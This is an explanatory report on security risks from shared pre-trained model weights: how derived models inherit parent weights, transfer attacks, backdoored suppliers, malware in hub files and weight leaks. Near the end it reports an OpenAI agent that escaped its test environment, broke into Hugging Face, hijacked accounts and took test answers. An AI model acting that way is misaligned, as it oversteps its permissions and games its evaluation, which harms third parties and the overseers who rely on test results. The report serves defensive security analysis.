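# Security risks of sharing pre-trained models, and what shared weights reveal about the models built on them

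## How new models are built from shared weights

Model sharing means passing a trained AI model to other developers, who run it as it is or adapt it to a new task. The shared model is mostly a file of numbers called weights, or parameters. A neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots and image classifiers, uses these numbers in a long chain of multiplications and additions that turns an input into an output. The code that uses them is short and often public. The weights determine what the model computes, so the same code can translate text with one set of weights and filter spam with another.

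Developers train a network by running it on examples, measuring the error, shifting the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeating. A developer can start with the weights of a model that somebody else trained, called the parent model, and train it further to produce a derived model. This saves a great deal of money and data. But even if a company guards its derived model closely, strangers may have the parent model's weights, which contain most of the same content, and may use them to attack the derived model. Whoever made the parent model may also have put something harmful in it before the company downloaded it.

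### Why developers start from a parent

Pre-training is the first and most expensive round of training, on a large and general body of data. At this stage, a language model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in a text. For images, developers often use exercises that need no human labels. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) lists public models pre-trained by restoring colour to grey pictures, putting shuffled pieces back in order, or working out how far a picture has been turned. Developers use these exercises because a network cannot do well at them without weights that pick out shapes and textures, and those weights are useful for almost any other task with pictures.

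In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts estimates by the research group Epoch AI showing that the cost of the most expensive training run to date has risen from under a million dollars a decade ago to hundreds of millions now. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 each year. Many shared parent models are far smaller than these, but pre-training even a modest one can cost more than a hospital or a small firm would spend on a single tool.

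The other obstacle is a lack of data, which many organisations find harder to overcome. Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif (2022), in *Federated and Transfer Learning*, give the example of a factory that wants to predict demand for each of its products. Collecting enough sales records for every product would take too long, so the factory would do better to take a model trained on similar producers' records and adjust it with the little data it has.

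In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) call adapting an open model the dominant way language models reach production. They work at Baseten, a company that adapts models for customers, so they see the part of the market where this is most common.

### Three ways to adapt a parent

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived from another only if it starts with the other model's weights and changes them. The change can be further training, merging with a second model's weights, or quantization, which stores each number at lower precision to save memory. Reusing only the architecture or code does not count. Further training matters most for this report, and developers do it in three main ways.

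The method that takes the least computation keeps almost all the shared weights unchanged. An image classifier has a large lower part, the backbone, which turns a picture into a list of features, and a small output layer, which turns the features into an answer. A developer can freeze the backbone, discard the old output layer and train a new one. ResNet-50, a common backbone, reduces a picture to 2,048 numbers. To sort pictures of pets into 37 breeds, the new layer needs 37 × 2,048 weights and 37 offsets, or 75,813 numbers. The frozen backbone has about 23 million.

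Full fine-tuning goes to the other extreme: every weight in the parent may move. If W₀ stands for one of the parent's weight matrices (a rectangular grid of weights) and W for the same matrix after training, then

W = W₀ + ΔW

where ΔW is the change. As arithmetic this is trivial, since subtracting any matrix from another of the same shape leaves some difference. It becomes informative when ΔW is small or simple. The practical drawback is that ΔW has as many entries as W₀, so each new task needs a complete new copy of the model. For GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020 with 175 billion weights, one copy takes 350 gigabytes.

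Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a way round this that has since become standard. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes W₀ and forces the change to be the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The developer chooses r, called the rank, and usually makes it much smaller than d and k. The model multiplies an input of k numbers by W₀, as before. It also uses A to reduce the same input to r numbers and B to expand those to d numbers, then adds the two results. (A fixed scaling factor on the second result helps with tuning and doesn't affect the argument.) B starts as all zeros, so the derived model is identical to the parent when training begins and diverges from it during training.

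The saving is easy to work out. Take a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 8, the sizes that *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses as its illustration. Full fine-tuning trains

4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers.

LoRA trains r × (d + k), which is

8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers,

or 0.39% as many. On GPT-3, with rank 4 and only two kinds of matrix adapted in each layer, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions then need about 354 gigabytes, against 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. The 350 gigabytes of the parent do not go away, though. The small file is useless without them, and a developer who folds BA into W₀ to make one ordinary set of weights can subtract it again later and get the parent back.

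LoRA's severe limit on the change to the weights reduces quality, but only slightly on ordinary tasks. O'Neill and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning 72 times on four customer datasets, with 5,000 training examples each. Full fine-tuning was equal or better every time, but LoRA achieved a median 98% of its improvement over the unadapted parent while training between 3.1% and 12.6% of the parameters. These shares are higher because they used rank 64 on every layer. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports that LoRA fell short by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 examples. *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026) found no discernible difference between the methods on an image backbone of 300 million weights. However, it used three runs per setting, and the spread between runs was larger than the difference being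 tested, so a modest gap may well exist.

Hu and colleagues expected a small rank to fail on some tasks, such as adapting a model to a language absent from its pre-training, where retraining all the weights could certainly do better. But developers choose a parent model because it already does something close to what they need, so a small change is usually enough.

### What the derived model keeps

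How much of the parent model stays unchanged depends on the training method. If the backbone is frozen, only the output layer changes. LoRA leaves every matrix the developer did not select identical to the parent's, and changes each selected matrix by adding the product of two smaller matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and its changes need not take this form. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* cites a finding by Biderman and colleagues that a LoRA-style product would need 10 to 100 times the usual rank to capture 90% of the variation in the changes from full fine-tuning.

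Models tuned with LoRA also behave more like the parent than fully fine-tuned models do. According to *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), their next-word probabilities stay closer to the parent's, while full fine-tuning fits the new data more tightly. *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that a model loses more of the parent's abilities as developers update more parameters and train for more steps.

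Hu and colleagues compared the overall size of a LoRA change with that of the original matrix in GPT-3, measuring each as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The original came to 61.95 and the change, at rank 4, to 6.91, about a ninth. But in the few directions where the adapter acted, the original matrix measured only 0.32, so the adapter made those directions roughly twenty times stronger. A derived model can therefore keep nearly all of its parent's weights and still behave quite differently on the task its developer cared about.

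In the equation W = W₀ + ΔW, an adversary who has the parent's file knows W₀ for every model built on it and lacks only ΔW. In the pet classifier above, the unknown part is 75,813 numbers out of more than 23 million. After full fine-tuning, the unknown part is as large as the model, but the adversary still knows where training began, and searching from a point close to the answer is much easier than searching from scratch.

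Many models can descend from one set of shared weights. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family trees among the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face, the largest public model hub. One small tree starts from Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and contains 146 derived models over five generations. Thirteen of its eighteen direct children are quantized versions, which involved no new training. The original weights reveal less about later generations, because a grandchild is W₀ plus two successive changes and a great-grandchild is W₀ plus three. Still, anyone who downloads Granite 3.1 learns something about all 146 models, including those whose developers never looked at IBM's original.

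### What an adversary knows, and what an adversary can do

Security researchers classify attacks by how much access the adversary has to the target, which here is the derived model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US standards agency NIST, sets out the usual terms, which come from work on models in general.

| Access to the derived model | What the adversary has | What that allows |
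|---|---|---|
| White-box | Its architecture and all its weights; in NIST's strict sense, its training data too | Exact calculation of how any change to an input alters the output |
| Grey-box | Part of the above, such as the parent's weights without the change or the private data | The same calculation on the parent, as an approximation |
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and see answers | Trial and error |
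| No queries | No answers from the target while preparing the attack | Only what the adversary can work out elsewhere |

NIST's grey-box category includes adversaries with any partial knowledge, such as the architecture alone, whereas Arakelyan and colleagues reserve the term for those who have at least the backbone's weights. The narrower definition is more useful for models that share a parent.

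The labels also conflate what the adversary knows with whether the adversary can query the target. Someone who has the parent model may or may not also send queries to the derived model. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studies the case without queries, which it calls "no-box" access. The adversary has the whole parent and knows that the target descends from it, but knows nothing of the fine-tuning data, method or settings, and gets no response from the target before the attack is ready. The paper justifies using the parent as a stand-in for the target by arguing that fine-tuning usually preserves "substantial representational continuity", meaning that the two models turn the same input into similar internal features. This assumption is about typical fine-tuning, and it is less likely to hold as developers change more of the model.

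Black-box attacks on image models tend to need between a thousand and a hundred thousand queries, according to Arakelyan and colleagues, and a service can charge for, slow down or notice that many. An attacker who has the parent model can do the same search on their own computer. The target's owner then sees only the finished input, which may look like any other customer's request.

### Reading the parent and supplying it

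All of this describes an adversary who reads the parent model's weights but did not make them and does not change them. The parent may be sound and come from a reputable laboratory. Checking it for tampering does not protect the derived model's owner, because this attack involves none. The adversary can also copy the weights today and use them against models that other people build from the same parent next year.

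An adversary who supplies the parent model has to act before the derived model is built. The supplier publishes a parent, or an altered copy of somebody else's, and waits for developers to build on it. Vassilev and colleagues describe suppliers who offer pre-trained models with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only under conditions the maker chose, and note that researchers have built backdoors that survive later fine-tuning. The same equation explains why, since a derived model that keeps most of W₀ can also keep whatever the supplier hid there. Hallaji and colleagues point out that little prevents this, because hosting platforms carry many variants of the same network under loose rules, and nobody can tell a harmful set of weights from an improved one by looking at the numbers. A supplier can also leave the weights alone and put ordinary malicious code in the model file.

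Unlike the reader, the supplier leaves something in the file that inspection might find. The same person can be both, since anyone who publishes a parent model has a copy of it. But the defences against the two hardly overlap, so a developer who has dealt with one should not assume any safety from the other.

An attack computed from the parent model's weights works the same way whether the owner posted them on a hub, lent them to a partner who passed them on, or lost them to a thief. Developers who build on a public parent know from the start that strangers have its weights, but those who build on a restricted parent may have counted on its secrecy. If the restricted weights leak, outsiders who could only send queries immediately become grey-box adversaries against every model already built on that parent. Replacing the parent afterwards does not help those models until their developers rebuild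 them.

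## Public model hubs and the scale of downloading

A model hub keeps each model in a repository, which is a folder with a public page and a record of every change. On Hugging Face, the repository's name combines the publisher's account name with the model's name, as in Ultralytics/YOLO11, a model that finds objects in pictures. The weights take up nearly all the space, and small configuration files describe the architecture, such as the number of layers and the width of each. A language model's repository also has the rules for splitting text into pieces, and usually a chat template, a short program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. GGUF, a format often used to run language models on personal computers, stores the weights and the template in one file, as Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. Other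 common formats keep the template in a separate file. Some repositories also include Python code for architectures that the standard software doesn't support.

A model's description page, or model card, can list its task, licence, training data and the model it was built from. Hugging Face sets the default fields, but a card need not include all of them, according to *Model Card Metadata Collection from Hugging Face*. Many cards omit information a security reviewer would want. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that models whose makers disclosed and released their training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025.

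Most developers never handle these files directly. They write one line of code containing the repository's name, and a software library downloads the files, builds the network from the configuration and loads the weights. Unless that line also specifies a revision, which identifies an exact version, the library uses the newest one, so the same program may load different weights later. Hugging Face's documentation recommends specifying a revision, but *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) points out that nothing enforces this. Another setting lets Python code from the repository run on the developer's machine.

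An adversary can download the same weights with the same line of code. Some publishers first require users to accept conditions or give their details, as Meta does for its Llama language models, but most still don't.

### From 39 models to 3.27 million

In 2017 the Caffe Model Zoo, a collection for users of the image-recognition toolkit Caffe, held 39 models. According to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), developers at the time fine-tuned models mostly for image recognition and could easily download well-known networks. Hugging Face began distributing models in 2019 with versions of two language models, Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2.

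The hub had 1.88 million model repositories by August 2025. theCUBE Research gives 2.43 million for January 2026 and 2.96 million for August 2026. On 26 November 2026 Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the hub and found malware in five. The number of repositories had grown by more than 300,000 since August, or around 3,000 a day.

About 85.6% of the models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, according to theCUBE Research, which leaves some 426,000 of the August total with 200 or more. The less-downloaded models include abandoned experiments, test files and near-copies of other models. The number of repositories therefore reflects how easy publishing has become more than how many distinct models people use.

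Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, the company that runs the site, for $12.93 billion. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promised that the platform would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia hardware. The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to a Reuters report that Stan (2026) summarises in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry but not the specific questions, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026). The deal had not closed by 4 December, and both companies still aimed to complete it in the first half of 2027, subject to regulators' approval, according to EconoTimes'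 *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

A new owner of the hub could change what it scans, which labels it requires and who may download models, but could not recall weights that people already have.

### What a download count measures

A model's download count is the number of times software has fetched its files. Hugging Face publishes one count for the past 30 days and another for all time. In the data accompanying *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (2025), the most downloaded model had 2.17 billion all-time downloads as of March 2025.

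*Economies of Open Intelligence* used Hugging Face's internal logs to get a cleaner figure, counting at most one download of a model per user per day and dropping every model with fewer than 200 downloads. The remaining 851,000 models had 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. This five-year total for nearly everything on the site is about the same as the raw count for one popular model. The paper elsewhere gives 1.7 billion downloads for the whole hub, without explaining the difference.

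More recent raw figures show the same gap. Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, took a snapshot of the 3,000 most-downloaded models on 9 July 2026. The most downloaded, a small model that turns sentences into lists of numbers for search, had 255.4 million downloads. That was 9.1% of the sample's total, which was therefore about 2.8 billion. These are almost certainly 30-day counts, since one model's all-time count had passed two billion sixteen months earlier. If so, these 3,000 models had more raw downloads in a month than the entire hub had in five years with duplicates removed.

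Automated software produces much of the excess downloads. Programmers routinely set up a server to test their program after every change, and the server often starts with an empty disk, so it downloads everything again. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, fetches a small and outdated Meta model called OPT-125M in its tests, although hardly anybody uses that model for anything else. A project that runs such a test 100 times a day adds 36,500 downloads a year. Counting only one download per user per day reduces this to 365, but none of those represents a deployed product.

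*Economies of Open Intelligence* often counts a download only if the model is less than a year old, so that downloads by old test scripts don't dominate the counts. This filter makes the counts less useful for assessing security risks, because it also excludes older parent models that products still depend on.

Download counts can also understate use. A company may download a model once, copy it to its own storage and run it on a thousand servers. It may also put the weights in a container image, a package that holds a program with everything it needs to run, and every customer who installs that package gets the model without downloading it from the hub. A model with a million downloads could be in one deployed product or ten thousand. *Economies of Open Intelligence* calls such figures "at best proxies for real usage" and recommends them for broad trends.

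### Which publishers people download from

The trends in concentration are clear despite these problems. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for between 40% and 60% of downloads, and the top 100 developers for over 90%. Then Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, drew in thousands of hobbyists who published their own adapted versions, and the big companies' share fell sharply. Concentration rose again in 2025 with the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Lambert and Brand (2026), who follow about 1,500 leading open language models, found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and have since widened their lead.

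Among models published between August 2024 and August 2025, the account with the most downloads was lmstudio-community, with 16.4%, against 9.6% for DeepSeek and 4.6% for Qwen. This account mostly repackages other developers' models in quantized form, so that they fit on ordinary computers. Three such repackagers accounted for more than 22% of downloads in that year. A repackaged copy keeps a close approximation of the original weights, so its users depend on the original developer's model even if they have never visited that developer's page. An adversary who has the original also knows nearly everything in the copy.

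Downloads are concentrated in a small share of models, but sources differ on how small. theCUBE Research attributes 99.2% of downloads to 1.5% of repositories, or about 44,000. Hugging Face (2026) wrote in March that the top 200 models alone account for 49.6%. The figure of 200 is probably a mistake, because *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports the same 49.6% for the 2,875 models that were among the top 200 in at least one of 265 weeks. Even 2,875 models are only about 0.15% of the hub, so downloads are still very concentrated.

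Most of these downloads are of small models. In 2025, the median downloaded model had 406 million weights, while a few very large models raised the average to 20 billion. A university group could therefore study a typical downloaded model in full on its own hardware.

### Family trees and missing labels

For an attack that starts from a parent model's weights, the number of models built on that parent is more relevant than its download count. A model card can list the parent and the type of change, such as fine-tuning or quantization, in separate fields. Linking each model to its listed parent produces family trees like the one Laufer and colleagues drew for IBM's Granite 3.1.

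Qwen has more derived models on Hugging Face than any other family. Hugging Face's open model report of August 2026, quoted by Constellation Research, counts 151,448 models derived from Qwen, compared with 82,506 for Google and 2.6 times Meta's total. Developers added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026, so at least a quarter of the Qwen derivatives counted were less than eight months old.

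The accuracy of these trees depends on labels that developers fill in themselves or leave blank. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that derivations were missing often enough that trained annotators were paid to trace them for its 2,875 leading models. Nobody has traced the other three million by hand. Stalnaker (2025), in *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*, studied 760,460 models because so little was known about how they relate to one another.

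One blank field can hide more than one model. Suppose a developer fine-tunes Qwen and names no parent, and forty others then build on the result and label their work correctly. All forty appear to descend from the unlabelled model, and none of them appears under Qwen. The loss grows with each generation. If developers filled in the field correctly 80% of the time (a rate chosen only for illustration), the chain back to the original would be intact for 64% of grandchildren and, after five generations, for

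0.8⁵ ≈ 33%.

A wrong label puts a model in the wrong family, and repackaging makes this mistake easy. The third-largest source of derived models in Hugging Face's report is Unsloth, an account that publishes compressed and ready-to-tune copies, many of them of Alibaba's Qwen models. A developer who starts from one of these copies may name Unsloth, Qwen or nobody as the source. If the developer names Unsloth, the new model is counted as a direct child of Unsloth's, even though its weights came mostly from Alibaba.

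Missing parent labels hinder defenders more than attackers. A publisher who discovers a flaw in a parent model needs a complete list of the models built on it to warn their owners. An attacker with one target needs to identify only that model's parent, and can do so by testing the handful of popular candidates.

### How flagged models spread

The October 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues is the fullest attempt to follow risky models through this system. They began with Insights DB, a database of Hugging Face scan results kept by the security company Protect AI. In January 2026 it listed 16,977 models as unsafe. The scanner flags a model if its file can run hidden code when loaded, if its architecture contains a backdoor, or if it includes operations that are dangerous when the model runs.

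The researchers then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for each model's exact name and checked whether the projects they found also publish software packages. They also followed each model's parent labels on Hugging Face in both directions and looked for the model in the code of Spaces, the small web applications that Hugging Face hosts.

| Where they looked | Flagged models found there | Extent |
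|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 projects |
| Software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 projects |
| Parents of other models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models |
| Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

More than a fifth of the flagged models were thus used in at least one program. Some of those programs are harmless, however. The most mentioned model, with 976 mentions, is a tiny dummy that Hugging Face made for automated tests. The most mentioned model after the test models is lxyuan/distilbert-student, which classifies text as positive or negative and has over 655,000 downloads. The researchers found it in 449 projects and 82 Spaces, and found 24 models derived from it.

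To see how programmers use these names, they traced each one from where it first appears to the command that loads the model, using 1,156 Python files from 817 projects and excluding test files. None of the recurring patterns they found included checking the model's origin or comparing the file with a known fingerprint. Where a condition came before the loading command, it tested something practical, such as whether a copy was already on the disk.

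A narrower test compared each model's flaw with the way the program loaded it. The researchers found 553 places where the loading method exposed the program to the model's flaw without a safeguard. In 272 of them, the programmer used a command that offers no safeguard against code hidden in the file. In another 261, a safeguard was available, but the programmer had left it out or switched it off. These 553 cases are much better evidence of danger than the 21,313 mentions, but they do not prove that anyone was attacked.

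Only 0.8% of flagged models had other models labelled as derived from them. Four parent models account for 206 of the 419 derived models, including 100 from YOLO11. Nguyen and colleagues reasonably consider their totals a lower bound, since they could not see private code or unlabelled derived models. They report that 43 of the 419 were also flagged, but most of the models derived from lxyuan/distilbert-student had not been scanned, so the true share may be higher.

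The count is also low because of the kind of flaw involved. The researchers examined how 289 of the flagged models load and found files that run code on loading or unsafe operations, but no backdoors. Code hidden in a file attacks the developer who opens it, but when that developer fine-tunes and saves the model, the software normally writes a new file without the hidden code. A LoRA adapter is an exception because it loads the parent's own file each time it runs. A child model also keeps much of its parent's weights, so knowing those weights should help an attacker against far more descendants than a flaw in the file does.

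### One parent, many descendants

YOLO11 has 100 derived models. An adversary who wants to fool all of them with an altered image, but lacks YOLO11's weights, needs a separate black-box search for each one. Arakelyan and colleagues put each search at 1,000 to 100,000 queries, so 100 searches would take between 100,000 and 10 million. With the weights, the adversary can compute the image once and send it to all 100 models, one query each.

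How many targets it fools depends on the transfer success rate, the share of attack inputs made on one model that also work on another. If n is the number of derived models and t the average rate, then

expected number fooled = n × t.

With n = 100 and a rate of 30%, again chosen for illustration, one picture would fool 30 models. An adversary who doesn't care which models are fooled can accept a much lower rate. At 5%, sending the same picture to all 100 models would take 100 ordinary requests and still fool five of them.

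The formula gives an average, but the number of models fooled may vary widely from picture to picture. The 100 models share a parent, and those with a frozen backbone compute exactly the same features from the same picture. A picture that disrupts those features may fool most of the models, while another fools almost none. If the models failed independently, nearly every picture would fool between 20 and 40 of them. Wide variation helps the adversary, who can make many pictures and keep the most effective one. It also means that one attack can disable many unrelated companies' products on the same day, and each company has to repair its own.

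Qwen's total of 151,448 derivatives is the wrong value for n in the formula, because Qwen is a family of models of different sizes and generations, and only derivatives that start from the same file share the same W₀. The published trees also omit the most attractive targets. A bank that adapts a public parent to detect fraud has no reason to upload the result, so its model is missing from the hub's counts, even though anyone can download the weights it started from.

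## Restricted sharing and how weights escape it

Some parent models are missing from the public hubs too, because their owners give the weights only to people they approve. An owner may want to charge for the model or protect patients whose records were used to train it. As long as the restriction holds, outsiders who attack a model built on that parent have to work by trial and error.

### Who receives restricted weights

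The lightest restriction is a gated download. On Hugging Face, visitors can see the file names in s2e-lab's research dataset *untrusted-model-loading-data*, but must agree to share their contact details before opening the files. Gated models work the same way, and the owner can approve everyone automatically or review each request. Meta gates its Llama models, but the licence on recent versions lets recipients pass the weights on, so other accounts offer the same files without a gate.

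Under a research licence, the developer also assesses each applicant. When Meta announced the first LLaMA in February 2023, it considered applications case by case, mainly from academic and other research organisations, and forbade commercial use.

Private repositories are visible only within the owner's account or organisation. Software opens them with an access token, a long string of characters that works like a password. The hub checks the token but cannot identify who is using it.

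Hospitals also exchange weights to learn from each other's patients without exchanging records. *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (Dayan, Roth et al., 2021) describes how 20 institutions trained a model to predict how much oxygen a patient would need. Each site trained a copy on its own records and sent the resulting weights to a central server, which averaged them and sent the average back for another round. Every site therefore held a full copy of the shared model.

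The strictest checks apply to models trained on sensitive records. Lehman and Johnson (2023) trained Clinical-T5, a family of language models, on notes from a Boston hospital and published it through PhysioNet, an archive of medical research data. Applicants must prove their identity, complete a course on research with human subjects and sign an agreement not to share their access. PhysioNet treats the weights much like the notes because a model can reveal parts of its training data.

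| Route | Example | What the owner checks | What discourages onward copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated download | Llama on Hugging Face | Account, contact details, accepted conditions | Licence terms, which may allow it |
| Research licence | The first LLaMA | Affiliation and purpose | Licence terms |
| Private repository | A company's unreleased models | A valid token | Employment contracts |
| Exchange between institutions | The COVID-19 oxygen model | Membership of the project | Agreements between the partners |
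| Credentialed access | Clinical-T5 | Identity, training, signed agreement | The agreement, and loss of access to the archive |

The last column contains only promises and penalties. The weights arrive as ordinary files, so a recipient can easily copy them to a memory stick. The owner can later withdraw permission to download, but this doesn't affect files the recipient already has.

Trust also gets harder to maintain as the number of recipients grows. If each of n recipients has a probability p of leaking the file in a given year, independently of the others, then

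chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 20 hospitals each independently have a 2% chance a year (a figure chosen only for illustration) of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 33%. With 500 recipients, each a quarter as likely to leak them, it is 92%.

### Two leaks by trusted recipients

LLaMA came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. On 3 March 2023, a week after the announcement, somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download all four. The link was to a torrent, in which everyone who downloads a file also supplies pieces of it to others, so Meta had no central server to shut down. The files presumably came from someone with approved access.

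Meta kept approving researchers and sent takedown notices to sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face. The notices got some copies and links removed, but the torrent kept circulating. In July 2023 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

Vicuna, a chatbot that university researchers built on LLaMA, shows how little the licence could still protect. The researchers had no right to republish Meta's weights, so in April 2023 they published only the difference between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's, which is ΔW in the equation W = W₀ + ΔW. Only Meta's approved recipients were supposed to have the W₀ needed to rebuild the chatbot, but LLaMA had been available to everyone for a month, so anybody could rebuild it.

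In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a language model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, and testers noticed that its answers closely resembled those of a model that the French company Mistral offered only as a paid service. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed within days that an employee of an early customer had leaked the model. He described it as an old model that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2, and said the leaked copy was quantized and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that helps an owner recognise its file.

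Llama 2 was already public, so everyone had W₀. The leak supplied an approximation of W, and subtracting W₀ from it gives an approximation of ΔW, the part Mistral had paid to create. Other users soon converted the compressed files into a form suited to further training and built new models on them. Mensch commented on the upload's page that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral, but he did not demand that Hugging Face remove the files.

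### Leaked keys and hacked suppliers

Many private models have been exposed by accident, because programmers often paste an access token into their code while testing and then publish the code. In December 2023 the security company Lasso reported finding more than 1,500 valid Hugging Face tokens in code on GitHub and Hugging Face. The tokens gave access to accounts at 723 organisations, including Meta, Google and Microsoft, and would have let a thief copy more than 10,000 private models. Many also allowed changes, so a thief could have replaced models too.

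In 2024, Hugging Face suspected that outsiders had accessed some of the keys that users store in Spaces, its hosted applications, and revoked a number of tokens, according to TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform*. In November 2025, Wiz, another security company, examined 50 leading private AI companies and found that 65% had leaked valid keys or similar secrets on GitHub. One token, in a deleted copy of a project, gave access to about 1,000 private models.

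In these cases researchers showed that outsiders could have taken the weights. At Fireworks AI, which adapts and runs models for more than 10,000 business customers, criminals did reach some weights. The company discovered on 6 October 2026 that someone was misusing its internal credentials. In its first notice, it reported no sign of access to customers' models or datasets (林, 2026, *警惕AI資安風險*). On 24 October intruders also reached its development machines through an outside cloud provider (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). On 9 November the company acknowledged in an update that the October intrusions had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts.

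Accounts differ on which breach exposed the models. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) attributes the exposure to the first, while Greig lists datasets and "other AI-related data" among the losses from the second. The thieves may have had little interest in the weights, since Fireworks links the attacks to a trade in stolen access to language models, in which criminals resell computing time that the victim pays for.

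A partly trained model would still be useful to someone attacking the finished one. If a customer was fine-tuning a public parent, a copy saved halfway through contains W₀ and much of ΔW, so it is probably a better stand-in for the final model than the parent is. A thief who also has the customer's dataset could try to finish the training.

Fireworks replaced credentials, isolated the affected systems and temporarily switched off some self-service uploads and downloads of datasets, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). Notion, which makes office software, disconnected its systems from Fireworks and deleted its data there. These steps don't affect copies already taken. The keys a supplier holds can also give access to other systems. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes how a key that the coding company Cursor had given Fireworks opened a store of records from Cursor's coding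 agents. Credentials in those records then let someone tamper with a software extension that Cursor distributed.

News reports also use the word "leak" for unauthorised access to a model, which is much easier to reverse than a leak of its weights. In April 2026, a group of outsiders gained access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations, reportedly by guessing its online location, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to AllSides' *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (2026). The group could send Mythos questions, but the weights stayed on Anthropic's servers, so the company could cut off the access once it was discovered.

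### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

A break-in at a hub could expose thousands of private models at once. In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to the test. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the attack ran from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible.

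Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* of 16 July 2026 mentioned only a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company published a much fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, on 27 July and later corrected some details. The table combines the company's summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), with the corrected findings as described in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

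| Part of Hugging Face | What the agent reached | What the investigation did not find |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' content | Five datasets, and metadata about search queries | Any effect on other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages |
| Internal systems | A database, production clusters, service credentials, and one stored secret containing 136 keys | Bulk copying from the database, or changes to it from the machines examined |
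| The company's own code | A few repositories, with permission to change them | Any unauthorised change that reached users |

OpenAI (2026) wrote that its models had obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. Hugging Face says only that the names and files of the five datasets suggest a connection with the test.

The investigators found no theft of model weights, public or private, but this finding depends on the logs and machines they examined. An intruder with 136 keys and permission to change code could have done far more damage if they had had a different goal. Hugging Face revoked the affected credentials and advised its users to replace their tokens.

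Reuters later reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts as early as May, in a story CNA published as *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026). Anyone who controls an account can download its private models without breaking into the hub. Finding no breach of the central systems is therefore weak evidence that individual accounts are secure.

### Why a leak is permanent

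A company can change a leaked password so that its server rejects the old one, but it cannot disable leaked weights. They run on any suitable computer with no connection to their owner, and a copy works exactly as well as the original. A court can order a website to remove a copy, but nobody can find out how many others exist.

The owner cannot repair the leaked copy either. Software companies fix flaws by sending out updates, which honest users install, but an adversary keeps the old weights because they match the models under attack. The owner also cannot remove any private data that the leaked model memorised. Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2023) point out in *Balancing Transparency and Risk* that deleting a personal detail from a website does not remove it from a model trained on that page.

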